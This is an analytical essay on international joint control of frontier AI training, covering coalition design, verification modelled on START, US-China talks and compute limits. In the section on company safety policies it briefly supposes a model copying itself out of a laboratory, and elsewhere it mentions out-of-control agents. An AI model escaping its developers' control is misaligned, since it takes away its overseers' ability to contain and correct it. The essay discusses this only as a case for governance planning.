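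A small coalition of allies could share secrets more easily, and it might control parts of the AI chip supply chain that outsiders need. Belfield notes that many steps in that chain depend on one to three companies. By comparison, the nuclear goods that supplier countries jointly restrict have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* accordingly draws its founding members from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and the countries essential to chip supply. This leaves out China, the closest competitor. Chinese models are six or seven months behind, so the coalition could not pause for much longer than that without losing its lead. If it speeds up whenever a Chinese company announces a new model, its members cannot sustain a pause on their own, however well they work together.

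Universal membership would leave no country where a banned run was legal, and it would give a say to everyone the technology endangers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, is a precedent, as If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out. But bargaining gets harder as members are added. Two states form one negotiating pair, ten form 45 and 191 form 18,145. A central forum spares states these separate negotiations, but its members may settle for whatever the least willing of them will accept. Chatham House, a research institute in London, sees this danger in the United Nations' consensus process. Talks have stalled if the text grows vaguer with each draft while training runs keep growing, even if every delegation still attends.

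Signatories can have different roles. In the United Nations, all members vote in the General Assembly, but only five can veto a Security Council resolution. Most states cannot carry out a frontier training run and could accept a ban without joining the council that administers it.

### What design theory predicts

Koremenos and colleagues set out to explain why international institutions differ so much. They assume that states design institutions deliberately, to advance their own goals, and they consider only explicit arrangements, which excludes tacit coordination. They compare institutions along five dimensions:

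- Membership is who belongs.
- Scope is the range of issues covered.
- Centralization is how far a single body carries out important tasks, such as collecting information or enforcing rules.
- Control is how members make collective decisions, above all by voting.
- Flexibility is how the arrangement adapts to new circumstances.

The mandates above differ mainly in how centralized they are. A common limit and a joint project may cover the same training runs, but the joint project puts far more of the work in one body.

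The theory links these dimensions to features of the problem that states face. The table shows its predictions for membership, centralization and control, and how they apply to AI.

| Feature of the problem | Predicted design | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to cheat | Fewer members, more centralization | A secret run could bring a lasting lead |
| Uncertainty about what others want | Fewer members | A rival may want safety or dominance |
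| Conflict over who gains most | More members | A limit may preserve one state's lead |
| Uncertainty about what others do | More centralization | Much progress happens inside data centres |
| Uncertainty about consequences | More centralization, more power to block decisions | Nobody knows in advance what a run will produce |
| Many actors | More centralization, less control for each | A run can endanger every country |
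| Unequal contributions | Unequal control | Two states hold most of the computing power |

Koremenos and colleagues call these predictions conjectures because they did not derive them formally. Each conjecture varies one feature and holds the rest constant. By their own account, the case studies published with the article broadly supported the conjectures.

The argument for fewer members starts with free riding, since each state in a large group is tempted to leave the effort to others. A club can prevent this by reserving the benefits for its members, because outsiders then have to accept its obligations to receive them. This was not possible with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because everyone benefits from its recovery. Joint control of AI training offers both kinds of benefit. A lower risk of catastrophe protects even a state that continues to train, but members can reserve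 advanced chips and jointly developed models for themselves. A club for AI therefore has to offer exclusive access to chips or models, because safety alone gives outsiders no reason to join.

A larger membership also creates more opportunities for breach. Koremenos and colleagues cite an argument by George Downs and David Rocke that when one of three states violates a treaty, the other two have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. Suppose each member able to carry out a frontier run has a 95 percent chance of complying for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is about 90 percent if there are two such members, but only about 60 percent if there are ten. States that cannot carry out such runs hardly affect this calculation. A treaty can therefore have many signatories without becoming much harder to enforce, provided few of them could seriously breach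 it.

Strict entry terms can also reveal what a state wants. Suppose any state gains 4 from membership but must open every large data centre to inspection to join. A state that means to comply loses 2 from inspection, and a state with a secret programme loses 6. The first joins and the second stays out, so a refusal suggests a secret programme. If each lost only 1, both would join and nobody would learn which had the secret programme. The World Trade Organization and NATO screen candidates by requiring difficult reforms before admission. For AI, this works better with smaller states than with the two leaders, because terms that kept China out would reveal something about its intentions but leave the club with no control over its training runs.

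Conflict over how to divide gains is a reason to admit more states. With only two rivals, each may treat the other's gain as its own loss. Adding members makes that comparison less important and allows more trades. This conflicts with the advice to keep membership small when states have an incentive to cheat. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest handling the two problems separately, by restricting membership to help with enforcement and widening the scope to help with distribution. The United States and China could, for instance, negotiate a training limit together with tariffs and chip exports. But a wider scope makes the agreement more fragile, since each added issue gives someone another chance to hold out for more, and a dispute over one issue can end cooperation on the others.

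Whether enforcement or the division of benefits matters more depends on how much a lead in AI is worth. Koremenos and colleagues observe that if a first strike can paralyse an opponent, enforcing an arms control agreement matters far more than how it divides the weapons. By the same reasoning, if a few months' lead in AI could decide the contest for good, a small membership with strict checks is best. If a lead brings mainly commercial profit, states will argue longer over who gets what, and a broader membership with more to trade makes more sense.

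A second conflict over control is that a large body works only if its members give up individual vetoes, but states want a veto when they cannot foresee the consequences of a decision. Joint control of AI could easily involve both many members and great uncertainty. Unequal control, in which only the states whose participation is vital keep a veto, would partly resolve this conflict. But the states with the most power to block decisions would then also be those whose companies create most of the risk.

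The theory assumes that states value future cooperation enough to sustain it, and it does not cover crises in which immediate incentives outweigh longer-term ones. It can therefore help willing governments design joint control, but it cannot show that governments will be willing.

### Four proposals

The most centralized of the main proposals is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which would make a single consortium the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. The consortium's members would ban every other training run above a set size and require cloud companies to block such runs. The paper suggests a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 had already used. Members would also track advanced chips and withhold both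 the chips and the equipment for making them from states that stayed out or broke the rules.

Researchers would first try to build provably safe versions of existing models inside a heavily guarded facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would move to more capable systems only if that succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. The United States and China could champion the project with an initial group of supporters, but any state could join the moratorium and share the benefits. Far fewer people would have access to the most sensitive research, and they would have to pass security checks. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could grow into a treaty, but they do not address political feasibility.

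The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, published in 2026, would also concentrate frontier development but give states more ways to stop it. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres, and supervise both the training and use of models. It is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority in 1952. A strong executive would run the organisation, member governments would check its main decisions, and a parliament could dismiss the executive.

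If a member broke the rules, the organisation could first restrict its access to the best models and finally cut its computing power. Separately, a sizeable minority of the states, perhaps 30 percent, could shut down a dangerous project remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack a data centre, so the sites would be far from cities.

The strategy relies on European states to start the process by forming an open coalition and announcing in advance which conduct by others might provoke intervention. The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community had recently been at war, but all belonged to the western side of the Cold War when they founded it. The United States and China are still rivals and might treat such an announcement as a threat rather than an invitation.

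Belfield relies more on national governments. Besides the allied project described earlier, he proposes three complementary institutions. Each state would regulate its own developers, an International AI Agency would monitor the national systems, and a Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to states without a certified system. The agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would also promote research and share benefits, so members would receive something in return for accepting oversight.

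This plan matches the theory's advice to keep the benefits inside the club, and its early stages are useful even if the later ones never happen. But Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and meanwhile the chip agreement loses force as excluded states learn to make their own chips.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and infrastructure but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. It would exclude the United States and China. Members would pool computing power, data and researchers in a few core facilities and share the resulting models. Appointed managers would run the partnership under the member states' oversight, because reaching consensus slowed earlier multinational projects.

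On the blueprint's projections, a leading training run would cost \$6.6 billion in 2028, up from about half a billion in 2025, and a leading computing cluster would cost nearly \$21 billion. Planned European sites would supply some 500,000 chips by 2027, while the United States already had the equivalent of more than a million high-end chips in October 2025, by the blueprint's count. Abecassis and colleagues argue that better research choices could make up for the smaller scale. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the two leaders. But some of these researchers have already left for American companies, and the partnership would have to win them back.

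The blueprint does not ban rival training runs, which is the important point for joint control. It would give middle powers a stronger position in later negotiations, and perhaps a safer model to sell, but it would also add another frontier developer that would have to agree to any pause. It is therefore a plan for sovereignty, and would contribute to joint control only if the partners used their stronger position to bargain for common limits.

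### Would Washington and Beijing accept limits?

Chatham House doubts that either leading power has reason to accept enforceable limits. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to constrain them through a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. On this view, serious governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than acting together.

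American law does not bind Chinese developers, so a treaty offers Washington limits on them that it cannot impose alone. That is reason enough to join only if the government fears foreign training runs more than it values its own freedom of action, and Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" suggests that at present it does not. The objection about China is strongest against a joint project or case-by-case approval. It is weaker against a common limit on computation, which inspectors might be able to verify by counting chips and checking how they are used, without reading any weights.

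The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was followed by pauses, a voluntary accord and a plan for talks, but no enforceable limit. Perhaps the incident did too little damage to count as the predicted kind of crisis, but it shows that a serious warning is not enough to produce such a limit.

Chatham House also finds that many developing countries care more about access to AI infrastructure than about strict rules. This is a problem for a treaty that only forbids things, and a reason to include chips or finished models in the bargain, as Belfield, and Hausenloy and colleagues, do.

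### Danger and power in a joint project

*Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a global cap on training, so that the consortium can study dangerous systems without being drawn into a race. A commenter on *international treaty for global compute caps* calls exempting the consortium from such a cap a very bad idea, arguing that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it makes no difference who builds it. A cap low enough to be clearly safe will tempt states to exceed it for their own critical projects, and a consortium training above any higher cap would be in as much danger as anyone else.

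Shared ownership can change the decision to start a training run, though the commenter is right that it does not make a given run safer. In the earlier example, a developer bore a tenth of an expected harm of 50, or 5, and stood to gain only 4, but went ahead because it feared being overtaken. Owners who together bore half the harm would weigh their gain against 25, and with rival runs banned they would not fear being overtaken. They would not start even for a gain of 20.

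So the objection succeeds if the danger comes from ignorance that more time won't fix, but it is much weaker if the danger comes from haste. Nobody knows which is true, so an automatic exemption for the consortium is hard to defend. The consortium could be subject to the same cap as everyone else until its members agreed that a specific condition for exceeding it had been met. Someone outside the laboratory would also need to judge whether MAGIC has failed to show safety and must stop, because its own researchers would have careers and reputations at stake.

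Even a technically safe monopoly would concentrate power. Its staff could misuse the models, the host country could seize the site, and the members could use their lead against everyone else. Early choices about membership may also be hard to undo. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Japan and Germany have never reversed the 1944–45 decision to exclude them from the Security Council, despite their later importance.

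Defenders of a joint project reply that a race also concentrates power in whichever company or government wins. Abecassis and colleagues add that partners with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold the technology from others. The deterrence strategy tries to divide power by letting states stop the central body. But a state able to disable the world's main AI facilities could use that threat to extract concessions.

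Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The network would divide power and allow more research approaches, but it would be harder to secure. Limiting several separate developers instead would avoid a monopoly altogether, but the members would have to monitor every developer and manage the competition that a single project is supposed to end.

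### A place for the companies

In all these arrangements, states make the binding decisions, although companies hold most of the knowledge and equipment. Chatham House warns that governments often depend on what developers choose to tell them. A council could therefore have legal power over a proposed training run without understanding it well enough to judge it. Britain initially committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Chatham House estimates is less than a major laboratory spends in a week.

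Companies could have a formal role without becoming voting members. Koremenos and colleagues observe that firms and other private bodies increasingly help design international institutions, and that some participants may have only a consultative voice. Developers could explain their plans to a council and challenge its technical findings, while national law could require them to disclose test results and obey the council's decisions. A vote would be harder to justify, because it would let companies decide on limits for themselves and their competitors.

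Belfield's allied project would make companies partners, whereas MAGIC would recruit their researchers. Both approaches would bring in expertise, but a partner that owns the data centres could threaten to withdraw them. The members would need enough staff and computing power of their own to check what the companies told them and to keep working if a company left.

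## Creating common knowledge of what is being trained

Even if every member can check what companies say, a joint pause may fail if the findings are not common knowledge, because no member is sure what the others have found out. Suppose American and Chinese intelligence agencies each discover that both countries have stopped their largest training runs, but neither government knows about the other's discovery. Washington may expect Beijing to restart for fear that the American run is still going, and may restart first to avoid falling behind.

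### Two states and an unreliable channel

Computer scientists call this difficulty the coordinated attack problem, which Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). In this problem, two generals on separate hills can win only if they attack together, and they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

Two states, A and B, can take the place of the generals. Both want to pause training on the same day, but each would rather keep training than pause alone. A proposes 1 March over a channel that sometimes loses messages.

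1. A cannot tell whether its proposal arrived, so it isn't yet willing to pause.
2. B receives the proposal and confirms it. B now knows the date, but A will pause only if the confirmation arrives, and B cannot tell whether it has.
3. A receives the confirmation and acknowledges it. A now knows that B knows the date, but it cannot tell whether B will receive the acknowledgement.

Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many. Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint pause if messages can be lost. If one could, there would be a shortest exchange after which both states pause. The state that sent the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so it pauses either way. The other state must then pause even if the message is lost, or the sender would be pausing alone. A shorter exchange without the last message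 would therefore be enough, which is a contradiction. A joint pause can be guaranteed only if both states would pause without communicating at all. The same problem arises when messages always arrive but nobody knows how long delivery takes.

This result concerns guarantees, but governments usually settle for good odds. Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that good odds may not help either. In a version of his game adapted to training, there is a 30 percent chance that A discovers that a new kind of run is dangerous. If the run isn't dangerous, each state does best to train, whatever the other does. If it is dangerous, the two states are in the assurance game described earlier, in which each pauses only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. When A discovers the danger, its computer automatically sends an alert. B's computer confirms the alert, A's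 computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a one in ten chance of being lost.

- Suppose B receives no alert. Either there is no danger (70 percent) or there is and the alert was lost (3 percent). The chance of danger is only about 4 percent, so B trains.
- Suppose A sends the alert and hears nothing. Either the alert was lost (10 percent) or it arrived and the reply was lost (9 percent). The alert is slightly more likely to have been lost, in which case B is training. A can be at most 47 percent sure that B will pause, so A trains.
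- Suppose B confirms the alert and hears nothing more. By the same calculation, its confirmation has probably not arrived, in which case A is training. So B trains as well.

The argument repeats at every later step, so the states never pause, however many messages get through. An exchange lasts ten messages on average, and both states know about the danger as soon as the first one arrives. Rubinstein found this paradoxical. He suggested that people don't use the mathematical induction that the argument requires, and would probably act after enough confirmations.

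### What the puzzles imply for diplomacy

The trouble in Rubinstein's game arises because the exchange has no agreed last message. Suppose the states agree beforehand that A will send one alert and B will not reply. A can then be 90 percent sure that the alert has arrived, which is enough for it to pause. If B receives the alert, it knows that A is pausing and pauses too. Both states pause in nine out of ten dangerous cases, and A pauses alone in the other. Negotiators should therefore specify which message puts a pause into effect, because further confirmations can create new doubt.

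A penalty for racing alone also helps. If it lowers the confidence each state needs from two-thirds to 40 percent, A's 47 percent is enough and the chain of doubt never starts.

Diplomats have better channels than the generals did. They can send the same message over several lines or meet in person, so a message is rarely lost altogether. It is more likely to arrive without either side knowing how the other understood it. Beijing may receive an American notice of a pause, but Washington may not know whether Beijing took it as a commitment or as a description of current plans. The ministry that received the notice may not have told the officials who supervise data centres. Agreed definitions and a named recipient help with these problems more than repeating the notice does.

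In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public events create common knowledge because the people present can see that everyone else is paying attention. He uses this to explain both ceremonies and advertising. A computer is more useful when many other people use the same kind, so its maker has reason to advertise during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that millions of others are watching. Chwe found that sellers of such products advertised on more popular programmes and paid more for each viewer they reached.

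A joint statement that two leaders read out side by side works in a similar way. Members can also create common knowledge in a closed meeting, which is useful when a training run is secret, provided they are all there and all receive the same text. If two leaders announce that they have paused, it becomes common knowledge that they said so, but members still need a way to check whether they have actually paused.

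### Experiments on shared and common knowledge

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested how much publicity matters to ordinary people. Participants played a butcher or a baker, and could either work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to make hot dogs with a partner for a higher one. They would receive the higher profit only if the partner also chose to work together.

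The experimenters varied how participants learned what the hot dogs would earn. Some had private knowledge. A messenger told them, and they had no reason to think their partner knew. Others had shared knowledge, because the messenger also told them something about what their partner had heard. In the common knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the information to everyone.

About 15 percent of participants with private knowledge tried to work together, compared with around half of those with shared knowledge and about 85 percent of those with common knowledge. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category. That would explain why a loudspeaker succeeds where Rubinstein's computers fail, since the people who hear it don't work through an endless series of levels.

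We can infer little about governments from the size of the effect. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, whereas a government has many agencies and months to consider its decision. The participants also had no reason to doubt the loudspeaker, and nobody could gain by working alone while a partner tried to cooperate. A government may suspect that a rival's announcement is a lie meant to slow it down. The experiments therefore support making credible facts public among the members, but they don't show how to make a rival's claim credible.

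### From declarations to an agreed record

The best precedent for creating this common knowledge between rivals is the START treaties, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The two countries signed START I in 1991, and New START was in force from 2011 to February 2026. The treaties' procedure had five steps, and each has a counterpart for training runs.

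Under New START, the United States and Russia first declared their missiles, launchers, bombers and bases in a database, with a unique identifier for every missile and bomber. Members of a training agreement could list their AI chips by serial number and location. They could also list each planned training run large enough to require reporting, with its start date, number of chips and expected FLOP. Lists like these would support the FLOP thresholds in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

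The lists also have to agree with each other. The hundred thousand chips in the earlier FLOP calculation can carry out about $6.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in six months. If a member's declared runs and customer services account for $5 \times 10^{26}$, the remaining $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ could have gone to an undeclared run above a limit of $10^{26}$. Some of the chips may have been idle or under repair, but the other members can ask the member to explain the difference.

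The second step was to exchange data on a schedule. New START required a full update every six months and a notification when something changed, usually within five days. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the first twelve years. With fixed dates, both sides notice when a report is missing. Six months would be too long for AI, because a ninety-day run could begin and end between two updates. Members would need notice before each run and reports during it.

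Next, each side let the other check. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to examine. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from the list and ask to see those chips. In the example above, a secret run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in six months would need about 16,000 of the 100,000 chips. If a member had moved that many to a secret site, a sample of 18 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. But sampling cannot find chips that a member never declared, so inspectors would also need manufacturers' sales records and the right to visit suspicious sites.

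The two sides then met, normally twice a year, in New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle ambiguities. Each side could raise doubts there before accusing the other of a breach, but the commission didn't always resolve them. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had made 41 bombers and 56 submarine missile launchers unable to carry nuclear weapons, and the dispute continued through several meetings. A commission for training runs would face harder questions, such as whether two runs that build on the same model count as one.

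Finally, after each inspection, a representative of each side signed a report of the findings, including any unresolved ambiguities. Each government can learn from a signed report what the other accepts, which it cannot learn from a satellite photograph that only Washington has seen, even if the photograph improves Washington's estimate.

New START's last years show what happens when countries exchange data without inspections. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the United States and Russia kept exchanging data until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Despite this data, the State Department could no longer determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022.

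Training runs are also harder to count than missiles, because the same chips can be used to train a model in the morning and to run one for customers in the afternoon. Counting chips tells members how much training is possible, but they need other evidence of how the chips were used.

### Three ways to verify a claim

Verification starts with a claim specific enough to test, such as "no run in this data centre exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP between January and June". "Our training is safe" is too vague. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into testable claims. It groups verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it treats as complementary. It also says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research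 and testing. Existing practice and earlier technical work give some idea of how the approaches compare.

Oversight relies on people, such as inspectors or embedded evaluators, who read records, interview staff, watch tests and ask why a company made a particular decision. They can examine things that instruments can't measure, such as whether researchers ignored a warning. This is the most familiar approach, since accountants, nuclear inspectors and outside testers of AI models already work this way. It also reveals the most, because an evaluator who understands a training run well enough to judge it has probably learned something a competitor would pay for. That might be acceptable when an American evaluator works in an American company, but much less so when the evaluator is Chinese. To limit what leaks, members could use inspectors from third countries or let inspectors work only on computers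 that stay at the site.

Proof-based methods replace some of that trust with mathematical checks. A developer can publish a hash of its model regularly during training. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer cannot later substitute a different model unnoticed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally store hashes of the weights they are working on. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of the run to check whether the declared data and code produced those weights.

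That check requires a person or trusted machine to handle the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. The method is far from ready for frontier models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and training it took many thousands of steps. Even a perfect proof would cover only the training run the developer declared.

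Infrastructure-based checks can help find the others through physical signs of computation, such as the number of chips in a building, its electricity use, its cooling equipment and the connections between machines. Frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, so limiting those connections can make a large run impractical. These checks reveal the location and size of data centres, which is sensitive information, but little about how a company trains its models. Inspectors could begin counting chips and reading electricity meters with existing tools. Tamper-proof devices that record chip activity still need to be developed and tested by both sides, and chips that enforce rules automatically would require even more trust in the hardware.

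Members would probably need all these approaches to confirm that a data centre stayed below the limit. Chip counts and electricity readings would show the maximum computation it could have done. Proofs would link the declared runs to part of that total, and inspectors would ask about the rest. A pause of a few months could begin with the physical checks, since an idle data centre uses much less power than a busy one. If the data centre kept serving customers, members would need to know what the remaining computation was for.

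### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The most important existing channel is the AI dialogue between the United States and China, which the two governments have described differently from the beginning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the leaders' May summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

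The American and Chinese accounts came closer in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for serious incidents. Caixin described the same two measures to Chinese readers, so their existence is reasonably close to common knowledge.

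The channel's purpose is much less clear. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when it would open, which incidents would justify its use, or what information each side would share. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent hoped to agree on protocols to give both sides a common understanding of the main risks, including out-of-control AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. Without such protocols, one government could treat a call as a routine notice and the other as a request to stop training.

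Bessent had higher expectations for November. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen, he said the dialogue would include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced statements of intent. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of their content, timing or application. Reuters reported that Bessent also described the unwritten understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety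 risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's statement is broader and contains no specific rule for military decisions.

Officials had planned a separate round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that round took place or produced anything.

Of the elements in the START procedure, the two countries have regular contact and the beginnings of a forum for discussing ambiguities, but no public arrangement to declare chips or training runs, exchange data about them or let each other verify the information. An incident line would not fill that gap, because the governments would use it to report things that had already gone wrong. It could still be a useful start if they agreed on which categories of incident to report and a deadline for reporting them.

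Chip policy will make a declaration harder to obtain. The United States kept export controls out of the September talks, as Stanciuc reported, and tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If China expects Washington to use a list of China's chips to find gaps in those restrictions, it has a good reason not to provide one. The two sides could begin with notices of very large training runs, which would reveal less about where the chips came from, or give their chip lists to a third party that reports only totals.

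*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, proposes a more permanent structure. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would work in subgroups. Participants would also consult after an incident and review what had happened. The plan adapts the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. The structure would resemble START's consultative commission but focus on incidents. Members would have to add declarations of training runs before the dialogue could support a pause.

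### What companies know about each other's plans

A government can declare only what it learns from its companies, and those companies also lack information about one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety policies with capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these thresholds are internal to each company and mostly address one kind of hazard at a time. Other companies can read a threshold, but they don't know how the company that set it would weigh the evidence in a crisis or how everyone else would respond.

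One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself further. No policy has a clear trigger for such a case. The company might pause everything or keep training to study the failure, and its rivals would have to guess which. Anthropic has said that it may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. Its conduct then depends partly on what it believes about its rivals, and a false belief could lead it to lower its safeguards unnecessarily.

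Mengesha draws on other fields for remedies. The International Health Regulations require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard categories for nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to negotiate the meaning of a warning during an emergency. For AI, he proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans for what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and the participants would revise them after drills and real incidents.

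The paper argues for the registry, but nobody has yet tested one. Its best support comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Mengesha reports that contributions collapsed when players didn't know where the danger threshold lay, even among people who wanted to cooperate. A registry cannot identify the real threshold for dangerous AI, but it can show companies the point at which their rivals intend to act.

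Companies have reason to resist because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. They could also file impressive plans and ignore them. Mengesha suggests that participants put up bonds, which they would lose if a declared trigger occurred and they failed to act. Someone would have to decide whether the trigger had occurred, which is difficult if the company holds the evidence.

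Even an unenforced registry would have been useful in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Its rivals learned of the pause from an announcement made after the decision. If OpenAI had filed a plan in a registry, they could have known beforehand that such an incident would lead to a pause, and prepared their own response.

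## Agreeing in advance what triggers a pause or a restart

Developers could learn from a registry what their rivals intend to do after an incident, but governments that share control of training have to agree on what all of them will do, preferably before they know whose company will be involved. Suppose a test shows that an American model can copy itself to outside computers. Washington would then have a reason to call the result inconclusive, and Beijing to call it alarming. If a Chinese model had failed the same test, they would probably have argued the reverse. Before the test, neither government knows which side it will be on, so both have reason to want a rule they could accept either way.

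### What the members have to write down

"Members will pause if a model becomes dangerous" is too vague to serve as a rule. The members have to specify what event starts the pause and what evidence counts, for example whether a company's own logs are enough. They also need to specify who judges the evidence, which training runs stop, how soon and for how long, and what has to happen before the runs can resume.

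If the agreement doesn't specify who decides whether a triggering event has occurred, a government whose company would have to stop can deny that it took place. Without an agreed response, one member may halt all its large runs while another only sends its company a letter. And without agreed conditions for relaxing a pause, governments will hesitate to start one because they can't tell how it would end.

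### Certain and uncertain danger lines

Two experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggest that much depends on knowing where a danger begins. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and a separate fund of €20. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 from their fund. The students could exchange nonbinding proposals and pledges first.

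Most of the groups that knew they needed exactly 150 chips succeeded. An equal share of 15 chips cost €6, and a student whose nine partners had each bought 15 could avoid the €15 loss by buying 15 too. Students cooperated just as well when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

It collapsed when the required number could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Groups then typically bought fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain. Within that range, each additional chip lowered the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the buyer. Including the five-cent payment, an expensive chip cost €1 and returned 20 cents to its buyer. The same chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the uncertainty had turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

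In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. If it is $w$ chips wide, an expensive chip pays for itself when

$$\frac{15}{w} + 0.05 > 1,$$

which means that $w$ must be less than about 15.8. A range from 145 to 155 is narrow enough, but one from 140 to 160 is not. The students' behaviour also changed sharply at a dividing line. They often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. Research that only moderately reduces uncertainty may therefore do nothing for cooperation.

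AI falls on the unfavorable side of that line. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and the limits in the main proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. The students shared one range and believed the experimenters about it, whereas governments disagree about whether a danger threshold exists at all. The result for uncertain losses is more encouraging, since it suggests that members can cooperate even if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. But even the smallest loss in the experiment, €10, was more than a student's share of the cost, so a government that thinks the danger is negligible is in a different position from any of the students.

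Members can partly make up for this by agreeing on a limit themselves. Even if they don't know whether danger begins at $10^{24}$ or $10^{26}$ FLOP, they can all know that a run above $10^{24}$ will bring a set response from the others. In the experiment, missing the target automatically led to the loss. Members who agree on a limit have to impose the loss themselves, so a precise number helps only if they are likely to notice a breach and act on it.

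### Limits measured in computation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. It sets a lower cap of $10^{23}$ on further training of existing models, which can add capabilities with little compute. For gpt-oss-120b, that cap is about 2 percent of the compute OpenAI originally used to train the model.

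Forethought sets a much higher limit in its plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite organisation. Members would need the project's approval for any run of their own above $10^{27}$ FLOP and would have to accept checks to confirm that the model could do little to automate AI research. The first GPT-4 took about 21 times the computation that Scher and colleagues would allow and about a fiftieth of Forethought's limit. Scher and colleagues set their limit low to stop well short of danger, because they expect no reliable warning. Forethought's limit is meant to keep rivals from overtaking a joint project that would itself train at the frontier.

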